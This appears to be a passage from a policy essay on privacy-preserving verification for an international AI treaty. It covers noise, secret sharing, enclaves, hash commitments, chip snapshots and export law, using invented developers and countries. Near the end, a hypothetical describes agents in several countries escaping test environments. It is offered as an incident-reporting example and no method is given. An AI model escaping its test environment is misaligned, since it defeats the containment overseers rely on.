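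In June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise in the statistics of its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, makes coarsening the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau explained that noise had raised concerns that statistics were "less accurate and less trustworthy".

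The evidence for that is thin. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data* that officials defended the order at a conference with anecdotes but no solid research. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy, told NPR that relying on coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the voting-district data. Because a census has millions of contributors, noise can preserve detail that coarsening would destroy, but using noise instead of coarsening would help much less with a compute total from 12 developers.

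The Bureau's business statistics are a closer parallel to AI. The Bureau already protected most of its economic indicators by withholding figures, so the ban hardly affects them.

The order doesn't apply to international bodies. Still, American negotiators would find it awkward to recommend that an AI treaty use a method their government has banned at home.

### Summaries of written reports

Differential privacy can also protect text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), at Google, built a system called *Urania* to summarise how people use chatbots. It groups similar conversations with added noise, then picks out common keywords and uses them to write a summary of each group. A private detail in one conversation shouldn't reach the summary, even if the AI model writing it doesn't filter out private information. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes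 how Google researchers later used the system to study image generation without being able to view individual images or conversations. It reports that an attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data found little leakage.

A secretariat could use something similar on thousands of minor incident reports to learn, for example, that agents often delete files by mistake. But Google's system protects a single conversation, while the store would have to protect everything a developer had reported. Many developers would also have to describe the same problem before the keywords stood out from the noise. If only two companies had seen a new kind of failure, the summary would probably leave it out.

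### Would states trust altered figures?

A government might refuse to rely on deliberately altered figures. The usual reply is that the secretariat can be open about how it alters them. It can publish the cap, the value of ε and the distribution of the noise without weakening the protection, as long as it keeps the random number secret. The Tax Policy Center, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, credits differential privacy with letting the Census Bureau report the effect on data quality more openly than in earlier censuses.

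That openness didn't win over the Bureau's critics. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010 and that their errors were much easier to see. Swapping had altered the data for decades, but users had been able to ignore the changes.

Country Q would have better reasons to complain than the census users did. Suppose the 12 developers' true total stays at 60 from one quarter to the next. At ε = 1 for each release, the published total would still rise by 20 units or more about 14 percent of the time. A nervous government could mistake that rise for the start of a surge and might respond by starting one itself.

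Noise is even less suitable for a yes-or-no question. If the secretariat were asked whether Fenwold broke the compute limit, then with ε = 1 it would have to give the wrong answer 27 percent of the time. Statements about compliance therefore have to be exact.

Q also couldn't tell an unlucky draw from a dishonest one. If officials under pressure from Country P published 35 when the true total was 60, they could blame the noise, because an honest draw would make the figure at least 25 too low about 4 percent of the time. Publishing the noise distribution wouldn't help Q, but it would help if several countries generated the noise together inside a joint computation, so that none of them could choose it.

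## Can totals be computed without anyone seeing the inputs?

Several countries could generate noise together through secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The same method can add up the developers' figures, so the secretariat could publish a total without holding the underlying records. Alternatively, the records could be put in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that should keep out even the machine's operator.

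### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose Fenwold used 420 units of compute this year, and two other invented developers, Osmere and Tallack, used 250 and 130. They want to publish the total without revealing their own figures to anyone. In additive secret sharing, each developer splits its figure into three pieces, called shares, and sends each share to a different server.

All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count. Fenwold picks its first two shares at random and gets 311 and 582, which add up to 893. Its third share has to be 527, because 893 + 527 = 1,420, and the last three digits of that are 420. Osmere and Tallack do the same with their figures. Each server then adds the shares it received and publishes the last three digits of the sum.

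| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwold (420) | 311 | 582 | 527 |
| Osmere (250) | 704 | 119 | 427 |
| Tallack (130) | 95 | 860 | 175 |
| Published sum | 110 | 561 | 129 |

The published sums add up to 800, the true total. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or readers would mistake 1,150 for 150. Real systems therefore use a much larger modulus.

The operator of Server 1 sees only 311 from Fenwold, which is a random number. If the operators of Servers 1 and 2 combine their shares from Fenwold, they get 893, but Fenwold's figure could still be anything from 0 to 999, depending on the third share. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) formally proves that any two of the three shares reveal nothing about the secret. If all three operators collude, though, they can add up the shares to get Fenwold's figure, 420.

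### Who would run the servers?

The inputs stay secret as long as one operator refuses to collude, so a state that runs a server doesn't have to trust the other operators. Suppose Country P runs one server, Country Q another and the secretariat the third. The inputs of P's developers would stay secret even if Q and the secretariat colluded. A developer in a country without a server would have to trust that P, Q and the secretariat will never all collude, which is probably a safe assumption if P and Q are rivals.

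Theft also becomes harder. If each of the three servers has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year and the break-ins are independent, the chance that thieves get into all three in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, far below the 0.5 percent that a central store would have to achieve. But the break-ins wouldn't be independent if all three servers ran the same software, because one unknown flaw could open them all.

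However, any operator can stop the calculation, because recovering the total requires all three sums. Q could switch off its server in the quarter when it starts a surge. Another kind of secret sharing needs only two of the three servers, which solves this problem but lets any two operators read everyone's figures.

An operator can also publish a false figure without anyone noticing. If the operator of Server 2 published 661 instead of 561, the total would come out as 900. More elaborate versions of the method attach a secret check value to each share, which almost always exposes an altered figure, but they take more computing.

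### What the total gives away

Secure multi-party computation protects the inputs during the calculation, but it doesn't limit what people can work out from the answer, which *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) explicitly leaves outside the guarantee. Fenwold can subtract its own 420 from the total of 800 and learn that Osmere and Tallack used 380 between them. If Osmere and Tallack tell each other their figures, they can work out Fenwold's exactly.

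The servers could at least apply the p% rule to the hidden figures before releasing anything. Osmere can work out that Fenwold used at most 800 − 250 = 550 units, which is 31 percent above the true figure, so this total would pass with p = 15. If a total failed, withholding it would suggest that one developer dominates, though people in the industry would probably know that already.

Differencing works as well on these totals as on any others. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measures how much an average salary reveals about one person's pay, including when people repeat the calculation on overlapping groups. A data store that published a total every quarter would repeat the calculation on almost the same developers each time.

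The method also doesn't check whether the inputs are true. If Fenwold enters 120 instead of 420, the servers will correctly calculate a total of 500. An analyst with access to the records might wonder why 12,000 chips had done so little work, but here nobody can see the individual inputs. The inputs therefore have to come with signed measurements from the hardware, or inspectors have to audit them.

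### Pay gaps and tax records

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed secret sharing for banks, which are in a similar position to AI developers. The public would see how much risk was building up across the financial system, and each bank would keep its trade secrets. By then the method had worked in Denmark, where about 1,200 farmers traded the right to grow sugar beets in an auction run by three institutions. According to *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014), it took about half an hour.

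Employers in Boston have used the method since 2016 to measure pay gaps. The Boston Women's Workforce Council needed payroll data, but companies worried about legal and commercial risks, and the outside organisations that might have held the data feared lawsuits (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, *PETs in Practice*, 2024). Boston University got round this by splitting the data in two. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to another organisation (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*). That organisation sends the university only the sum of everyone's random numbers, and the university subtracts it from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total.

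The first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). For 2025, 101 organisations supplied 125,000 records, and women earned 88 cents, up from 79 cents in 2023 (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*, 2026). Companies choose whether to take part, so some of the change may come from differences in which companies participated.

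Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that the university and the council could read the data if they colluded, but argue that legal and reputational risk would stop them. That may satisfy employers in one city, but the university houses the council, and rival states would want operators that are more independent of each other.

Most of the effort in Boston went into working with people. The project took two years to start, partly because the university had to explain the method to business leaders and make it work with web browsers and Excel spreadsheets. A company can correct a mistake by resubmitting its figures during a session, which usually lasts two weeks, but the council has to settle all its questions before the session begins. An AI secretariat working this way couldn't follow up on a surprising total until the next session.

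Estonia took on a much larger calculation. Universities and technology companies suspected that IT students were dropping out because they had found jobs. To check, statisticians had to link education records to tax records, which Estonian law keeps secret. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two agencies holding the data split 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records among three servers. The finance ministry's IT centre, the state information system authority and Cybernetica, which developed the software, each ran one server and signed a contract not to collude. The ministry's IT centre also reviewed the source code, and it could stop the analysis at any time by switching off its server.

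The study found that only around 20 percent of the IT students graduated in the period it covered. But those on bachelor's courses worked no more than other students, so jobs probably weren't the main reason so few graduated. The statisticians also repeated the study with ordinary anonymisation, which excluded 10 to 30 percent of the sample because their educational details were too unusual. The resulting estimates of how many students had jobs were off by 4 to 13 percent. Estonia has since used the same system to compare the employment of students with special needs from different kinds of school, according to Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely*.

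Preparing the data took 384 hours of computing. A larger test dataset had taken only 60 hours in the laboratory, where the servers communicated over a local network instead of the internet. The operators also had to restart their servers about 25 times, and because they worked for separate organisations, each restart could take a working day.

Mistakes were hard to find because nobody could look at the data. The software handled missing entries in a way the analysts hadn't expected, so most students appeared to have no income. Correcting that took about two weeks of computing, partly because an analyst accidentally ran the old version again. Later someone mixed up the codes that showed whether students had graduated or left. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the error was found very late, and the operators shut down the system on the agreed date before the statisticians could redo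 them all. An AI store would have the same weakness. People would notice if a wrong unit made Fenwold's compute total a thousand times too high, but an honest error of 30 percent could go unnoticed for years.

### Cyber losses and trade figures

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) platform presented in *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) is a closer parallel to a store of AI incidents. Companies rarely share details of cyberattacks, because they fear for their reputations and don't want competitors to learn about their defences. Seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees each, contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The companies could decrypt the result only if each used its own key, and the keys could decrypt nothing else. The costliest problems were malware, attacks through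 network ports that should have been closed, and poor handling of security logs. Each had caused total losses of more than $1 million.

All seven companies said they had blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through such ports were among the most expensive. Encrypting the answers to a questionnaire does not make them more reliable. An AI developer could likewise report in good faith that its test environments were sealed when they were not.

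Magrefty later showed in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, that the platform's totals revealed sensitive information about individual companies. The platform's developers had recognised part of the problem, saying that a larger sample would make the results less likely to reveal the size of a single loss, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. A store with a dozen AI developers would be only slightly better protected than a platform with seven companies.

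Governments have also tested privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) for official statistics through the UN PET Lab. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, founded the lab in 2019 with national statistical offices and the UN Statistics Division. In its first trial, the lab looked for differences between what one country said it had exported and what another said it had imported. A difference could come from fraud, bad records or simply re-exported goods. The Living Library lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands as participants.

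AI monitoring could use the same comparison. If an exporting country recorded 100,000 advanced chips sold to Country P, and P declared only 70,000, inspectors could ask about the other 30,000 without either country showing the other its customer list. The trial tested whether the software worked, but it used published figures for goods such as wood pulp and clocks, and all five countries were on friendly terms. It therefore couldn't show whether rivals would trust the software with secrets.

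### How an enclave works

An enclave keeps all the records on one machine and relies on the processor to protect them from whoever runs it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which would work like this for a store:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
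2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes, and the signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Fenwold and the other contributors each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. They can calculate the right hashes themselves by building the software from its public source code. Each also sends a random number that the attestation has to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
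5. If everything matches, the contributors send their encrypted records. The enclave runs the agreed program, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

An attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. A program that sent every record to Country Q would still have a valid attestation, so the contributors have to read the code first. This is awkward when the code is secret, as it often is when outsiders test an unreleased model. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

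Enclaves first appeared on ordinary processors, but large AI models run on graphics chips. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip with this kind of protection, known as confidential computing. The protection works with an enclave on an ordinary processor and slows computing by less than 5 percent. A secretariat could add up a dozen numbers without an H100, but it might need one to have an AI model read thousands of incident reports.

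The contributors have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator won't collude. They also can't inspect the lowest layers of the software, because the manufacturer keeps those secret. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make these chips, are all American, so China would object to the chips as it would to American cloud servers.

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat current enclaves. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider can perhaps accept this risk, since the provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if it spied on them. But a state that hosts the store controls the building and can give its engineers months to work undisturbed. They might read the other countries' records. If they extracted the chip's signing key, they could also falsely attest that particular software was running. Inspectors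 from several countries could seal the machine and watch it. The members could instead choose a neutral host, but that host's intelligence service would have the same opportunity.

### OpenMined's tests with AI companies

OpenMined has spent several years testing private access to companies' systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its 2023 project with Dailymotion, a French video platform. Researchers wrote their code using invented data, and Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data without needing an enclave. The researchers saw only the results. They found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

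Dailymotion could have refused the question, as could the companies in OpenMined's other projects. Beers and Toner want laws that would make companies answer important questions. A treaty would need a similar rule so that a cheating state couldn't block such questions.

In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing took only 71 seconds of that. Agreement would take far longer with dozens of governments reviewing the code.

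The first test with real secrets took place in 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google DeepMind put its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with an H100. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons about dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

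This was a real advance, but it would not be good enough for rival states. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that Google couldn't easily rewrite all its code with open-source parts, so some of it escaped inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestations. AVERI could reasonably accept Google having those roles because Google wanted a credible score, but Country Q couldn't rely on Country P in the same way.

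Larger models would be harder to test because they need many chips working together. An observer might learn something about a model from the timing of the messages between those chips, even if the messages are encrypted.

### Which method would suit which job?

| | Secure multi-party computation | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for simple sums, slow for complicated analysis | Less than 5 percent slower than normal on an H100 |
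| Whom must contributors trust? | At least one server operator | The chip's manufacturer and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Flexibility | Each new kind of question takes planning and new code | Can run almost any program, including an AI model |
| What can a suspicious government check? | It can run a server itself and read the software | It can check the attestation and the software, but not the chip |

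*The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* cites a secure version of one algorithm that, in 2014, was about 720 times slower than the ordinary version. Later systems are faster, but at that rate a five-second job would take an hour. That delay would hardly matter for a total from a dozen developers, so secure multi-party computation is the better choice for compute totals. It lets a government rely on its own server instead of a foreign chip.

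This kind of computation also suits the most important compliance question, which is whether every developer is below the limit. The servers could compare each developer's hidden figure with the limit and publish only a yes or no. That answer would be exact and would reveal very little else. If it was no, a mixed team of inspectors would have to find out who had exceeded the limit.

An enclave makes more sense for jobs that nobody can plan in detail, such as searching incident reports for a new kind of failure. The secretariat could also combine the two methods by putting each of the three servers in its own enclave in a different country. An attacker would then have to break into all three to get the inputs.

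Under either method, Country Q can't redo the analysis its own way, unlike members of the nuclear test ban system. Q can confirm that the servers ran the agreed calculation, but if it thinks the calculation was the wrong one, it has to persuade the others to run another.

### Adding noise to the answer

Both methods leave the answer unprotected, so the secretariat may want to add noise to it. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) recommends considering differential privacy for this purpose. *Secured histories* (2010) points out that with encrypted sums, nobody has to see the individual figures to add the noise.

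The servers have to be careful about how they produce the noise. If each of the three servers added its own, two colluding operators could subtract theirs, so each server's noise would have to be large enough to protect the inputs by itself. In the example of 12 developers with a total of 60 units, where ε = 1 required noise with a standard deviation of 14, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 24, or 41 percent of the total.

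Having the servers generate a single random number together would be better. Each operator supplies random digits as shares. The servers combine the digits without revealing them, turn the result into noise of the right size and add it to the hidden total. If at least one operator's digits are truly random, nobody can predict the noise or remove it afterwards, and the standard deviation stays at 14.

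This would also stop officials from blaming the noise for a total they had falsified, but only if the servers use the check values that expose an altered share. A dishonest operator could still alter the total in a system like Estonia's, which didn't have that protection because it assumed that the operators would follow the rules.

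## Could the records stay with their owners?

Joint computation protects the developers' figures while the servers add them up, but an inspector who wants to check one figure still needs the record behind it. A treaty could leave those records with the developers or their governments. The secretariat would hold only a commitment to each record, a short cryptographic fingerprint that hides the contents. If the secretariat asked to see a record, its owner would have to disclose it, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it.

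### How a commitment works

Most commitments use a hash, like the ones that identify the software in an enclave. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash.

But Country Q doesn't need to work backwards from the hash if it can guess the record. Suppose it has the hash of Fenwold's training-run record and knows the format. There might be 90 plausible compute figures, 100 plausible chip counts, and 365 possible dates each for the start and the end. That makes about 1.2 billion combinations, which a single graphics chip can hash in about a second. Fenwold therefore has to add a long random value to the record before hashing it, and keep that value secret. With 256 random bits, Q would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for every guess.

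If an inspector asks for the record a year later, Fenwold hands it over with the random value. The inspector hashes the two together and compares the result with the deposited hash. If Fenwold has changed 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.1 × 10²⁵, the hashes won't match.

Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest letting each side choose a function it trusts and combining the two, so that the combination is secure if either function is.

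They designed their scheme for North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea fears the Americans would use the list to choose bombing targets if talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and open it site by site as the talks progressed. The list has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, even where there is nothing to declare. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until only one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets North Korea prove what it declared about one place without revealing anything about the others.

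The empty entries are useful when the Americans suspect an undeclared site. They can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to show what it declared there. If it declared nothing, a special inspection follows.

An AI treaty could require an entry for every known data centre and every week, including weeks with no large training run. Inspectors could then ask what was running at Eastmoor in the first week of May, and the number of entries wouldn't reveal how many runs there had been. Each quarter's commitment could also include the hash of the previous one, so nobody could replace an old record without being detected.

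### What an audit can catch

Opening every record would expose nearly as much as a pooled store, so auditors would normally open a sample. Suppose 10 percent of the records are false and the auditors draw 20 independently. The chance that they find at least one false record is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

The draw has to come after the owners commit, and neither side should control it. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could use a public source of random numbers to choose which missile silos to show to satellites as empty.

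The 88 percent figure holds only if the auditors recognise every false record they open. A matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed, so if Fenwold lied in the original record, the hash will still match. To detect the lie, the auditors need something to compare the record with, such as Marrick Cloud's records or the electricity bills. The table shows what happens if they recognise only half of the false records among the 20.

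| Share of records that are false | Auditors recognise all of them | Auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 64% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% |
| 1% | 18% | 10% |

The bottom row is the worrying one because a state might need to hide only one very large run. It would be safer to open the records of all the largest runs and sample the rest.

Sampling can't find a run that nobody recorded, however large the sample. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that proving something doesn't exist is much harder than proving it does. Counting chips helps, because each chip that inspectors can account for is one fewer available for a secret project. If Marrick Cloud accounts for 39,000 of its 40,000 chips at Eastmoor, the other 1,000 could perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. But that calculation doesn't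 cover undeclared data centres.

### Getting evidence from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to catch unrecorded runs on known chips. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and hashes it. The hash goes somewhere the chip's owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
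3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer has to match each hash to a transcript.
4. The developer opens the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs there repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they really lead from one saved version to the next. They then check the run against the rules, and the inspectors learn only the result.

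The formula used for the audit also gives the number of chips to inspect. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, about 4 percent of them took part in the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the participating chips would store at least one hash in a month. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8 percent chance of exposing the run, and about 60 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching it. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 24,300 inspections a year, so the method suits only very large runs.

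Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. There are probably more than ten million chips now, but the largest runs have grown too, which makes them easier to catch.

The hardest part is detecting a fake transcript. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a trick in which code that appears to train a model copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. Inspectors could insist on a random order for the training data and test whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments, and someone may invent a better trick. Inspectors do have one advantage, because the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will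 run.

Harack and colleagues name Shavit's scheme as the main inspiration for much of their own, but they avoid its snapshots because chips can't yet take them. They would get the hashes from enclaves or from networking equipment that hashes the data passing between machines. The developer would later open the data in a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build, and the centre would delete it after the check. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) warns that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets that the United States or China is determined to steal.

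Baker and colleagues would add several independent checks, including sensors attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They also suggest ways to limit what the owners themselves store. For example, an owner could send hashes of all its data and let the inspectors use only the hashes to choose a few items to keep. The owner could delete the rest within days if nothing looked wrong. Keeping a month of users' prompts would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. Training transcripts are bulkier, since each saved version of a model may take terabytes.

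### Could mathematics replace the inspector?

A zero-knowledge proof lets Fenwold convince an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Fenwold could prove with little computation that the compute figure in its committed record is below 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the figure. But this wouldn't prove that the figure was right. Fenwold would also have to prove that the training happened as recorded, which takes far too much computation for large models.

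*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, each step builds on earlier ones, and the process often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model that is tiny by today's standards. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

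Some narrower proofs are already practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of parameters, and reduces the proof time to 17 to 31 seconds a step. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take two to four days.

Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. This could support a rule about what a model can do, but not one about how much compute was used to train it.

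### How nuclear inspectors look without taking

Nuclear inspectors have long examined some secret information without taking it away. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending the documents to the agency, as long as inspectors can come back and read them again. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI.

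The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, in which the state limits what inspectors see to protect commercial and other secrets. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the state isn't hiding nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for surprise inspections. A state can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and let inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of opening them all.

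At Eastmoor, inspectors could count chips and read serial numbers while the screens were off. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about such visits because inspectors would mainly see the layout, machines and cables they came to check. Bucknall and colleagues are more worried that inspectors would learn about security systems. Both could be right, since knowing a camera's blind spot could be very useful to a saboteur even if it is of little use to a competitor.

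Warheads are a harder problem, because almost any measurement of one reveals something about its design. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that would measure the radiation from a closed container but show only a green or red light. Both sides still had to trust the instruments. The host might worry that they stored the measurements, and the inspectors might worry that the host had rigged them to show green.

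In 2014 Glaser and two colleagues proposed a method that lets inspectors read the detectors themselves. If a genuine warhead would add 700 to a detector's count, the host secretly loads that detector with 300 beforehand, so the total comes to 1,000. The host loads the other detectors the same way, each with a different hidden number. With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the design, but a fake that adds only 600 to the first detector brings it to 900. The inspectors also choose at random which loaded detectors to use on which warhead, so the host can't safely prepare a special set for a fake.

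Baker and colleagues likewise want AI compliance tests to output as little as a yes or no, because even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm. But inspectors can learn more by combining several answers. If they could ask whether Fenwold's compute was above any figure they chose, each answer could halve the possible range, and ten would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance.

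### What the secretariat would lose

If owners kept their records, a thief who broke into the secretariat would find only hashes. The secretariat would no longer have to be ten times as secure as the developers, and an official in Country Q would have nothing to pass to a company at home. Thieves could still break into the developers' systems, but the treaty would add little to that risk.

The secretariat would work more slowly, though. If satellites showed a burst of activity in Country P, analysts with a pooled store could search it the same day. With only commitments, they would have to write to every developer in P and perhaps arrange visits. If each request took two weeks and the answers raised new questions, a month would pass before they knew whether P had started a surge.

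Developers could also lose records, or delete them and blame a disk failure. A hash, which can prove that a surviving record is genuine, can't restore a lost one. The treaty could require an encrypted backup at a second site and limit the share of records a developer may lose. If honest developers lose 1 percent of their records, an audit of 20 records will find three or more missing only about once in a thousand times, so three missing records would justify a full investigation.

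Refusal is a more serious problem. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. That works well against a company whose government supports the inspection, but less well against a government, which may have other reasons to refuse. Iraq, for example, kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Country P could also close all its records at once in a crisis, when the others most needed them, whereas a pooled store would still have everything P had reported up to that day. The secretariat could reduce this danger by opening some records every month, so that it always had recent findings and would quickly notice a refusal.

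The loss I would find hardest to repair is the ability to notice patterns across countries.

Suppose developers in five countries each see an agent use the same unusual method to escape a test environment. Each may treat it as a minor oddity, and the secretariat can't connect the five reports, because the hashes of similar records look nothing alike. Incident reports are therefore a poor fit for this approach, and developers should send at least the cause and the affected software straight to the secretariat. Training-run records suit it much better, since inspectors mostly need to check them one at a time and can usually wait a few weeks.

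## Do export controls allow the data to be shared with rival states?

Even if Fenwold were willing to open a record to a foreign inspector, it might still need its own government's permission. Export control law covers information as well as goods, and both the United States and China have moved to tighten it for AI since October 2026. The American rules would not restrict most of the useful fields in a store. China's rules on data and secrets would be harder to satisfy because they can cover figures that contain no technical knowledge.

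### When does information count as an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules also cover "technology", officially defined in DTSA's *Technology Definitions* as information necessary for activities such as the development, production, use, installation, maintenance or repair of an item. Design data and layouts are typical examples of development technology, according to SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*.

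Whether technology needs a licence depends mostly on whether it concerns an item on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips. Under the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, the controls apply to technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. BIS defines "required" narrowly, as only the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. For a chip, that would include the circuit layout but not the number sold.

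Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in April 2026, showing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Visual inspection is enough if it reveals technology, so if a Chinese inspector at an American data centre reads a controlled chip design on an engineer's screen, the company has exported the design to China. Letting the inspector count racks is not an export, because it reveals no technology.

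Technology is exempt from export controls if anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Fenwold could therefore publish an unclassified design on its website without a licence, but might need one to give the same design to a Chinese official in confidence.

Encrypted files can also be exempt. Fenwold could keep an encrypted backup in Geneva if it met the required standard and gave no third party the key. The exemption doesn't cover files that a company deliberately stores in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and it doesn't allow a foreigner to decrypt exempt files. The exemption would therefore suit a treaty that leaves records with their owners. The secretariat could also hold hashes, because nobody can use a hash to learn how to build a chip.

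### Four records under the American rules

The simplest case is a national total. If the United States reports that its data centres hold 400,000 advanced chips, the figure doesn't help anyone design, make or repair one. So it isn't "technology" as the Bureau of Industry and Security defines the term, and the bureau's rules don't apply to it.

The same reasoning applies to most of a site-by-site chip inventory. Marrick Cloud could report 40,000 chips of two types at Eastmoor, along with the power supply and the address. It would have to be more careful with drawings of the network that connects the chips, since those might count as technology for a controlled computer. Export law is meant to protect know-how, so it would not hide a data centre's location, even though a saboteur would want that information. Governments can classify a sensitive address under separate secrecy laws.

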